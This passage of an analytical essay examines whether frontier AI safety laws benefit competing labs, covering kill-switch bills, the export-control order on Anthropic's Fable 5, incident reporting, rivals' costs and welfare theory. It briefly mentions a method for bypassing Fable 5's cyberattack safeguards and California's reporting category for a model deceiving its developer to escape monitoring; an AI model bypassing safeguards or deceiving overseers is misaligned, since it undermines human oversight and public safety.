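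Several federal proposals would go further and let officials stop a model altogether. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A Senate draft includes a similar power over releases (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Any of these would cause the kind of loss that the delayed lab suffers in the four-lab example, except that a block has no fixed length.

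### The order against Anthropic

The United States has already restricted one company's models under a law written for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control directive barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that evening. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

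The government feared that attackers could bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the bypass method it had seen uncovered only minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic is right, it lost its newest product over an ability that its rivals continued to sell. The government presumably judged the danger differently, but its letter didn't detail the concern, so outsiders had little basis for assessing it.

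The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly and reports critics' complaint that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Government intervention also hurt a competitor, OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after a similar request.

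The ban probably caused Anthropic much less lasting loss than the headlines implied. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely moved its central forecast of a company worth about $1.1 trillion, though it made very bad outcomes more likely until the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its share offering on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the forecast's median date. The valuation is one forecaster's estimate, and it covers the whole company, which can absorb a loss of sales that would ruin a smaller one. The loss could have been much larger if the order had lasted six months or if Anthropic had had no other products to sell.

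Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that similar restrictions could return and could harm its reputation whatever the eventual outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The filing also warns that the company's stance on safety could itself bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A firm's relations with the government may therefore affect its chance of losing under the rules.

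The four labs could not have welcomed a rule like this order in advance, because no one had published a test that Fable 5 could pass or fail, so no lab could have estimated its chance of being stopped. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a transparent and fair process. The case is good evidence of how a blocked release can burden a single firm, but it is little help in estimating how often a proper testing law would block releases.

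Customers lost as well. National Law Review warned companies that their internal tools might have been sending requests to the banned models automatically and might have to be disabled or rerouted. Counting only AI developers' losses from a block leaves these companies out.

### Secrets and reputations

An incident report can damage a firm's reputation, and an audit can expose how its models work. The state laws limit both risks. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary with the names removed. Officials may still pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Because so few developers are above the thresholds, readers may also be able to guess from the summary which one had an accident.

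Secrecy also reduces the benefit of reporting. In the earlier example, each lab gained 12 from reading its rivals' reports and lost 5 by writing its own. If rivals see only an anonymous summary a year later, each lab loses less than 5 but also gains much less than 12, because a summary that is safe to publish may lack the detail others need to fix the same weakness. The labs still benefit overall only if the reduced gain is larger than the reduced loss.

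California also requires firms to report only some safety incidents. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near-accidents would stay private, so firms would avoid embarrassment but would have to discover for themselves problems that their rivals had already found.

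A developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify what it took out and keep the full version for five years. The Illinois audit exposes more, because the auditor sees the unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies, but the auditor will still know what they contain. Few people have the expertise to audit frontier models, so the same auditors may well work for several competitors, and the firm with the most unusual methods has the most to lose from that.

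Damaging information can also come from outside the firm. NDTV Profit reports that a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, told the government about the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) found it strange that the trigger was one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which had put about $8 billion into the company. The disclosure led to a government order, which was far more serious for Anthropic than bad publicity. If labs come to expect that admitting a weakness may take their product off the market, they will be slower to admit one, and a reporting law will have to work against that fear.

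### Giving away plans

A duty to report computing power can reveal a model before its developer is ready to announce it. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will. Large training runs take months of planning, so the duty to notify can arise well before the run is over. The Commission publishes a list of models it classes as posing systemic risk, but it must protect trade secrets when doing so.

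The established labs probably lose little from giving notice, because everyone already assumes they are training something large. A newcomer that hoped to surprise them, or a company that had not disclosed its move into frontier AI, loses more. The notice goes first to a regulator, not to competitors, so the loss depends on how well the regulator keeps secrets and how soon the model appears on the public list.

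The United States had a broader version from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and safety test results, and to report large computing clusters. The state laws use the same threshold to define which developers they cover, but California's does not require a developer to announce a training run. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a yearly statement. A privately held developer will have to name anyone who owns 5% or more of it, which may interest its competitors, but will not have to disclose its next model.

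### Who supported the Illinois law

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315, the Daily Herald reports. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, opposed it. Governor JB Pritzker defended the law partly by saying that guardrails could "benefit both industry and the public", according to Capitol News Illinois.

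The support of two large labs shows that they could tolerate the law, but not that they expect to gain from being bound by it, because the industry had already helped to make such laws less costly to companies by the time they endorsed it. The New York law is the clearest case. Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that pressure from technology companies led the governor to scale back what the legislature had passed. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments cut the highest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue. California had likewise cut its highest fine from $10 million to $1 million while SB 53 was before the legislature.

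The audit is harder to explain as a formality. Latham & Watkins (2026) describe it as a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York, yet the two labs supported the bill that contained it. They may have wanted credible evidence of their own care to show customers, or a check on rivals' promises that they could not verify themselves. They may also have expected the audit to burden other developers more. The version engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage also requires every large developer to pay a pro rata share of the state's cost of running the scheme. If that cost were divided equally, a developer with revenue just above $500 million would pay a larger fraction of its revenue than OpenAI would.

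### Raising rivals' costs

In September, Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. One answer is that leaders can seek costly rules and profit from them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, while its smaller competitors complained that limits on advertising would preserve its lead.

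The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that cuts its prices to weaken its competitors has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable at once, even if they stay in the market. It can be profitable even if the firm's own costs rise, provided the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does.

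A safety rule that costs every firm the same amount can hurt small firms and help a large one. Suppose a large firm sells 40 units at a cost of 6 each, while many small rivals sell 4 units each at a cost of 10, and competition among them keeps the price at 10. A new law then makes every firm pay 4 for an audit. The audit adds 1 to a small rival's cost per unit but only 0.1 to the large firm's, so the rivals that survive must charge 11. If the large firm also charges 11 and still sells 40 units, its revenue rises by 40 and its profit by 36. It still gains if it keeps at least 33 of those sales. Its customers pay the higher price, and the rivals that cannot sell at 11 close.

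In this example the audit makes nobody safer. A firm that wanted such a law would still have good reason to call it a safety measure, and its public statements would sound much like those of a firm that sincerely feared an accident.

Exempting the small firms reverses the result. If only the large firm pays for the audit, its rivals' costs stay at 10, so the price stays at 10 and the large firm is 4 worse off. This is the best reply to the charge that the state laws protect incumbents. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A start-up that builds products on someone else's model, or trains a small one of its own, has no duties under the developer rules.

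The reply is weaker for firms in the middle. If one of the small rivals in the example came under the law while the others remained exempt, it would pay 4 and could not raise its price, so it would bear the whole cost. The closest real case is a frontier developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue and competes with companies a hundred times its size. The revenue test also counts affiliates, so a small lab that belongs to a large corporation gets no exemption for its size. Because the test is based on revenue, a lab that has raised billions but has not yet sold anything avoids the main duties.

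The thresholds a firm asks for are better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would ask for a low computing threshold and no financial test. Anthropic's June proposal used the same low computing threshold as the EU, but exempted developers without large AI revenue or research spending. This is evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to burden start-ups, but it doesn't show whether the company would mind a rule that burdened other well-funded labs.

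### The charge of forming a cartel

A second accusation against rules that slow development is that they create a cartel. The American Conservative makes this accusation in the title of its article on Amodei. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit output, usually to keep prices high. Its members are tempted to break their agreement, just as labs that promise to test their models are tempted to break that promise. A law that forced every lab to wait before using a new model would remove that temptation without the legal risk of a private agreement.

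The revenue and compute thresholds do not fully address the complaint about a cartel. They protect small firms from being driven out, but the complaint is that the large firms stop competing with one another and their customers pay more or wait longer. Exempt firms could undercut the large ones only if they can build comparable models, and a developer that trains with a tenth of the computing power may be no threat to a cartel at the frontier.

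A useful safety rule differs from a cartel in the source of the firms' gain. In the four-lab example, the labs gain only from fewer accidents, so if the accident risk were zero, every lab would lose from the rule and none would want it. A cartel's members would want their rule even with no accident risk, because they gain from weaker competition. In practice, a slower pace could bring both kinds of gain at once, and we can't tell from the firms' enthusiasm how much of each they expect. To estimate that, we would have to compare the fall in risk with the changes in prices and in the quality of what customers can buy. A duty to test or to report incidents restricts competition much less than a compulsory wait, so the cartel accusation is stronger against Amodei's pacing proposals than against the state laws already passed.

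### What happened under data protection law

No one has yet measured how AI safety laws affect competition among frontier developers, because the oldest of the state laws took effect only in January 2026. Economists have, however, measured the effects on competition of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. It applies to firms of all sizes, with only minor relief for small ones.

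In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the GDPR took effect. In the first week afterwards, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than smaller ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained the most relative to the rest.

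This pattern fits the theory of rivals' costs, though customers' choices produced it. Websites that could be punished for a vendor's carelessness had a reason to stay with large, familiar vendors. But by the end of 2018, total vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, and the change persisted only in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have overreacted at first, then relaxed when regulators issued few fines. If so, the lasting harm to smaller firms depends on both what a law requires and how strictly regulators enforce it.

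Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The economists used a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app and how users choose among apps to estimate that the regulation reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

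The loss of new apps matters more than it would if they had all been small failures. Developers cannot tell in advance which app will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of them from trying also prevents some of the successes. But the estimate of the long-run loss depends on the model, and the drop in the number of apps comes from comparing one store over time, so it would include the effects of any other changes to the store in those months. The economists acknowledge that the consumer estimate also leaves out whatever people gained in privacy.

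These results are evidence against applying heavy fixed duties to every AI company regardless of size. They are much less relevant to SB 53 and similar laws, which exempt almost every company that resembles a small app developer. There are also far fewer frontier developers than app developers, so the exit of one could remove a large part of the competition, whereas a store with millions of apps can lose a third of them and still offer plenty of choice.

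The websites' behaviour may be a better guide to the AI market than the apps' exit. A bank choosing an AI supplier might prefer one with a published framework and a clean audit, even though no law requires it, and an exempt lab would then have to buy an audit to compete. But the shutdown of Fable 5 gave customers a reason to spread their work over several suppliers, which would help exempt labs. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

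Start-ups that are exempt today cannot count on staying exempt. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions still facing California. The statute requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature has also said that it may need further laws if smaller companies' models become dangerous. If California extended the full duties to smaller developers, the evidence from the app store would become much more relevant.

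## Does the expected gain survive when firms know their position or disagree about the odds?

In the four-lab example, every lab gains 3 in expectation because each has the same one-in-four chance of a delay. Real developers know more about their own chances. A lab whose next model is unusually good at finding software flaws can guess that a test for that ability will delay its release. Suppose that when the legislature votes, all four labs know that one of them has a 70% chance of delay and the others 10% each. The lower accident risk is still worth 8 to each lab and testing still costs 2, which leaves a gain of 6 before any delay. A delay costs 12, so the lab with the 70% chance has an expected delay cost of 8.4 and an expected net loss of 2.4. Each of the others has an expected delay cost of 1.2 and an expected net gain of 4.8.

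Together the labs still expect to gain 12, but the rule is no longer an ex ante Pareto improvement because one lab now expects to lose 2.4. A payment of 0.8 from each of the other three would be enough to cover that loss and make the rule an ex ante Pareto improvement again, and each payer would still expect to gain 4. Smaller differences in the chance of delay need no payment. When a delay costs 12, a lab expects to lose only if its chance of delay is above 50%, so labs with chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would all still expect to gain.

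### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people can agree on general rules more easily than on particular decisions. Econlib republished the relevant chapter as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. People who choose a constitution can't tell whether they will win or lose later votes, so even if they are selfish, they do best to support rules that would serve someone who sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Players discussing the rules of a game also don't know which rule will help them in a particular round.

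Even if the labs know who is exposed this year, they can all expect to gain from a lasting rule if a different lab is exposed each time. Suppose the testing rule will apply to four generations of models, and a different lab has the 70% chance in each. Over the four generations, each lab expects to lose 2.4 once and gain 4.8 three times, for a net gain of 12, or 3 per generation. A lab that expects to lose this year therefore still has a selfish reason to accept the rule. If the same lab is exposed every time, it expects to lose 9.6 in total and has no such reason.

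Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a sharply divided society where people can predict the coalitions and one of them already has a clear advantage. They also list the conditions under which someone would push for a slanted rule, including being able to predict which issues will come up and how a fair rule would settle them. Those conditions are hard for someone drafting a constitution to meet, but much easier for a company reading a bill about one kind of test, with a revenue threshold it can check against its own accounts. The argument is therefore more convincing for a framework that will govern many future tests than for a statute aimed at models already in development.

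A legislature also doesn't need every firm's consent, which matters if the labs have to negotiate payments. Buchanan and Tullock point out that under unanimity each voter can try to extract the whole benefit in return for agreeing, because nothing passes without their agreement. The exposed lab needs 2.4 to break even, but if the rule required its consent, it could hold out for nearly all of the 14.4 that the others expect to gain.

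### Before, between and after

Economists call the stage between ex ante and ex post the interim stage. At this stage, each party knows its own position but not everyone else's. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six concepts of efficiency, based on the stage at which one measures welfare and whether one accounts for people's incentives to hide what they know.

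In the four-lab example, suppose the exposed lab is chosen at random, with each lab equally likely, and each lab then learns its own probability of delay.

| Stage | What each lab knows | Result compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Any of the four could turn out to be the exposed lab | Every lab expects +3 |
| Interim | Its own chance of delay | The exposed lab expects −2.4 and the others +4.8 |
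| Ex post | Which lab had the delay, and whether the rule averted an accident | −14 or +86 for the delayed lab, −2 or +98 for the others |

The rule is the same in every row, but it benefits every lab in expectation only in the first. A legislature that votes at the interim stage could say that the exposed lab would have agreed if it had not known its position. John Harsanyi based an argument for utilitarianism on this kind of imagined ignorance, but a lab that knows its position has no selfish reason to ignore that knowledge.

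Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example in which everyone rejects a rule that is efficient once one allows for incentives, so efficiency alone doesn't guarantee that the parties will stand by a rule. They call a rule that can resist such rejection durable, and show that some efficient rules are durable.

Compulsion can keep a rule in place at the interim stage. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet for paying for public goods, such as clean air, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. The scheme is fully efficient, but it works only if participation is mandatory, because some people would refuse to take part once they had learned their own position. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when participation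 is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, the chance of funding a project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make the group better off. The Academy suggests that this may explain why French villages, which needed unanimous consent, drained their marshes and enclosed their fields much later than English villages did.

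This supports making the testing rule compulsory, but it doesn't show that every lab gains. If a scheme has to be mandatory because some participants would otherwise leave, those participants expect to lose from it.

The payments of 0.8 also create a problem if only the labs know their own chances of delay. A lab with a 10% chance that passes as the exposed one receives 2.4 instead of paying 0.8, a gain of 3.2. If two labs both claim a 70% chance, the regulator knows that at least one is lying but not which one.

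*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) works through a similar problem in the sale of an object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each value is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A mediator asks for both values and, whenever the buyer reports the higher one, sets the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from telling the truth and $45 from claiming $80, so the seller lies. Myerson finds that the best symmetric plan that keeps both sides honest gives up some worthwhile trades, about one case in twelve. A regulator who wanted honest reports from the labs might likewise have to accept payments that don't exactly match the labs' losses.

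### When every lab approves and somebody must be wrong

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to keep disagreeing about how a rule would work, but thought analysis and discussion could settle these disagreements. Unresolved disagreement can make a bad rule look good to everyone.

If the cost of a delay rises from 12 to 28 and each lab thinks its own chance of delay is 10%, each subtracts 2.8 from 6 and expects to gain 3.2, so all four approve. But the rule always delays exactly one lab, so the true chances add up to 100%, while the labs' estimates of their own chances add up to 40%. If the labs agreed on the odds of delay, whatever those odds were, and kept the same accident figures, their expected gains would add up to 4 × 6 − 28 = −4, so at least one lab would expect a loss.

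Each lab's view is internally consistent. Each thinks the other three share the remaining 90%, perhaps because it believes its own safety work is better than theirs. The mistake shows up only when someone adds the four estimates together.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. In an example from Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group would be glad to see the old way of life disappear, and expects the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

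Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for ranking options, and that a bare preference isn't a reason. If the observer may use only the preferences and reasons of the people concerned, and those reasons conflict, the observer has no way to decide between them. The vote in favour of the bridge therefore doesn't show that it should be built, though it may still be a good idea. The villagers disagree about what is worth having as well as about what will happen. The labs' case is starker because they all want to avoid losses and disagree only about facts, so at least one of them has the facts wrong.

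### The no-betting test

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates harmless disagreement from harmful disagreement. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief under which they would all prefer it, even if none of them holds that belief.

They illustrate it with two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third, so both like the bet, but there is no single probability at which both would expect to gain. In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but doesn't dare risk her own $1 million. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30% and still likes the deal, because half the profits would be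 worth the risk to him at any chance above about 18%. Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, but their deal passes because both would want it at either estimate.

The original testing rule, with a delay that costs 12, is like the second deal. Even if every lab wrongly puts its own chance of delay at 10%, each would still expect to gain 3 under a shared belief in equal chances. With a delay that costs 28, the rule fails. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared belief under which every party expects to gain exists only if every weighted average of the parties' gains is positive in at least one possible outcome. Here, whichever lab is delayed loses 22 and the other three gain 6 each, so the equally weighted average is a loss of 1 in every outcome.

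This result depends on treating the accident figures as settled. The costlier rule passes if the labs may also suppose different accident figures. For example, if they all believed that the rule cuts the accident risk by 9.5 percentage points instead of 8, and that each lab was equally likely to be delayed, every lab would expect to gain half a unit. Gilboa and colleagues warn that the list of possible outcomes needs care, because a change that had failed can pass if the list includes an outcome in which everybody enjoys eternal bliss. They still prefer to allow beliefs that nobody holds, because when the parties contradict one another, all of them may be wrong.

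*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) closes this gap with a stricter version, which requires that everyone gain according to each party's actual beliefs. The reason is that nobody acting in good faith should enter a deal they think will hurt the other side. The costlier rule fails this version. Imagining different accident figures can't change that, because the test uses the labs' actual beliefs, and they believe in the 8-point reduction. Each lab also thinks that the other three labs' chances of delay add up to 90%, so it must think that at least one of them has a chance of 30% or more and an expected loss of at least 2.4.

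The two versions can also give different results for the original rule. Suppose one lab privately gives a rival a 60% chance of delay, while that rival thinks its own chance is 10%. Both labs approve of the rule, and it passes the first test. It fails the stricter one because the first lab believes its rival is about to lose 1.2 by mistake. The stricter test seems too demanding for legislation, because a competitor's low opinion of a rival could disqualify a sound rule.

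The stricter version has one practical advantage. Gayer and colleagues show that two changes can each pass the no-betting test but fail it together, which can't happen under the stricter test. A legislature that tightens a rule in stages should therefore apply the no-betting test to the whole package as well as to each amendment.

Both versions assume people can put a number on their uncertainty. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) revises the test for people who can't, and who judge each option by its worst expected result within a range of probabilities. Under the revised test, a shared range can justify a change that no single shared probability could. Suppose an accident will cost one of two labs 100, and a rule would prevent it at a cost of 51 to each. Under any single shared probability, at least one lab loses from the rule, because together they pay 102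 to save 100. But if both think either lab's chance of being the victim could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and each plans for the worst, each compares 51 with an expected loss of 70 and accepts the rule.

The revision doesn't justify the rule with the delay of 28. The rule in the two-lab case removes a danger whose odds are unclear, but the testing rule creates the danger of a delay, so labs that plan for the worst will like the testing rule even less.

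### Whose odds should count?

A company could object that if four well-informed firms want a rule, a regulator who discounts their beliefs is replacing their judgement with its own. The no-betting test partly answers this objection, because the regulator needs to know what each lab stands to gain or lose in each outcome, but not what the labs believe or which of them is right. The regulator also doesn't need to be an expert on AI to see that four chances of 10% don't add up to 100%.

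The objection is stronger when a firm is sceptical of the danger. Suppose one lab thinks the original rule cuts the accident risk by 4 points instead of 8. After subtracting 2 for testing and 3 for the chance of delay, it expects to lose 1. The rule then fails both versions of the test, because each requires every party to actually approve. Both versions allow an approval to be discounted if it rests on a mistake, but neither allows a missing approval to be counted as given. If the legislature replies that the lab does gain in expectation, it is relying on its own estimate of the danger and should say so, though that estimate may well be better than the lab's.

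A legislature could hardly avoid using some estimate of the odds, because even if it rejects the testing rule, the labs still face a 10% chance of an accident. By contrast, Gilboa and colleagues mainly had financial deals in mind, where both sides keep what they already have if a regulator refuses permission.

A regulator may also know something that none of the firms knows. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball assumes it was the only one and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white and that both are wrong, because the number is two. Similarly, labs that confidentially report flaws to a regulator may each think their own flaw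 is a rare exception, while the regulator, who reads all the reports, can see that it is common. In Mongin's example the mistake disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, which suggests that a regulator should share what it can before it overrules anyone.

### What a regulator would need to know

To claim that every lab gains from the rule, a regulator needs to know the cost of a delay before it needs to know any lab's odds of one. With the accident and testing figures unchanged, even a lab that is certain to be delayed gains if a delay costs less than 6. If it costs more than 24, at least one lab must expect to lose, however the chances of delay are distributed among the labs. The odds matter only if the cost is between 6 and 24. The regulator then has to show that no lab's chance of delay is above 6 divided by the cost, which is 50% for a delay that costs 12 and 30% for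 one that costs 20.

Past releases are the obvious evidence of a lab's chance of delay, but there are few of them. If a lab has released ten models and a comparable test would have held up one, the usual 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from below 1% to about 45%. This range is narrow enough to show that the lab gains if a delay costs 12, but not if it costs 20. New models also differ from old ones. The regulator could gather more evidence by trying the proposed tests on models already on sale and by comparing how long testing takes with each lab's release schedule.

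The labs' own forecasts are less reliable, because labs have reason to exaggerate their chance of delay if they hope for a payment and to understate it if they are trying to attract customers or investors. Release plans and internal test results from before anyone proposed the rule are better evidence, as are formal warnings to investors.

The regulator can also check the labs' forecasts against one another. A real testing law wouldn't delay exactly one lab every time, so four labs that each put their chance of delay at 10% could all be right. Their forecasts add up to an average of 0.4 delays per round of releases. If trial runs of the tests suggest an average of one, the labs approve of the law partly because they are too optimistic, and the regulator should recalculate their gains with the higher figure before claiming that they all benefit.

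## Does a good chance beforehand justify the loss to the firm that suffers it?

Suppose the delayed lab in the four-lab example ends up 14 behind and asks for a justification. The legislature could reply that the rule was a good bet for that lab when it was adopted. This ex ante justification appeals to each party's prospects at the time. The lab might answer that the legislature knew some lab would probably end up 14 behind, and should have had a reason ready for whichever lab that was. An ex post justification addresses the party that will foreseeably lose, and counts that party's loss in full instead of multiplying it by the probability that it occurs.

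Philosophers have developed both views with examples about people, such as patients, hostages and farmers. Applying the views to labs assumes that a company can have moral claims of its own, which is a separate question.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known formal result in this dispute is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, meaning expected well-being, and that whoever decides for the group ranks them by the expected value of some measure of social good. It also assumes that the decider follows the ex ante Pareto principle, which counts every ex ante Pareto improvement as better overall. Harsanyi proved that, under these assumptions, the measure of social good must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

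*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* draws a strong conclusion from assumptions that seem mild. It breaks expected utility down into simpler conditions. One is that if one prospect is better than another, it is still better after the same chance of a third prospect is added to both. The conclusion is that if everyone's utility gets equal weight, only the total matters, however unevenly people share it.

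The testing rule raises the labs' expected total by 12, so a legislature that meets Harsanyi's conditions and weights the labs equally must favour it. It must favour the rule even if it knows in advance which lab will be delayed, because the total is still 12 higher. Under the theorem, the delayed lab's earlier chance of avoiding the delay therefore has no special importance. The legislature would justify the delay to that lab on the grounds that the others gained more than it lost.

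The theorem assumes the ex ante Pareto principle and doesn't prove it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) add that the theorem extends poorly to economists' standard framework, in which people form their own probabilities and may disagree about them. They think this casts doubt on using the theorem for any purpose.

Another problem for the principle is that a lab's prospects depend on how we describe it. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* compares two solutions. The first requires only that nobody loses under at least one way of describing the parties, but the paper argues that this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. The paper's preferred solution is to require that nobody loses under any description. The testing rule would fail that stricter version, because a lab described as "the lab that the rule will delay" expects to lose 6.

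### A million separate choices

Contractualists don't add up gains and losses across people. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection wins, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. Contractualists then need a way to measure the objection of a person who may come to harm but probably won't.

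In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) multiplies the harm by its probability. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains this view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child, so Frick would choose it. Anyone choosing for a single child would do the same, and Frick treats the whole programme as a million such choices.

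Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, sets out another of Frick's arguments. Suppose Clara is the only patient and the risky vaccine fails her. She has no complaint about the choice, because it was the best one for her at the time. An unlucky child in the mass programme faced the same odds. If that child has a complaint, it must be because other children were at risk too, and it's hard to see how their risk could make this child's treatment any worse. Likewise, if a lab would accept the testing rule's costs and odds as the only company in the market, the presence of three others gives it no reason to object.

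### Two children and two medicines

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that it is sometimes irrational to choose what is in everyone's expected interest. They imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment, with a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one child with perfect sight, with a utility of 1, and the other with a severe impairment, with a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for both.

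Teresa cares about the total, but cares more about helping whoever is worse off. If she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine, because raising Bill from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more to her than keeping Adam at 1. She would make the same choice to help Adam if she knew that Bill would be the lucky one. She knows in advance that she would choose the equal medicine in either case, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

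Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve expect the reply that a guardian who cared only about Adam would want the gamble, and so would Bill's guardian. But both guardians would want it only because neither knows what will happen. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky one while his guardian still thought the odds were even, she couldn't justify the gamble to Bill by saying that his guardian had approved. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the approval of uninformed guardians is equally suspect when Teresa is uninformed too, since she knows that one of them would oppose the gamble after learning the facts.

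The same numbers show why Harsanyi's theorem holds. If Teresa ranks both unequal results below the equal one and goes by expected value, she must also rank an even gamble between them below it. Yet both children have better prospects under the gamble. So nobody can combine extra concern for the worse off with both expected-value reasoning and the ex ante Pareto principle. Harsanyi assumes both principles, which rules out the extra concern. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve keep that concern and give up the Pareto principle.

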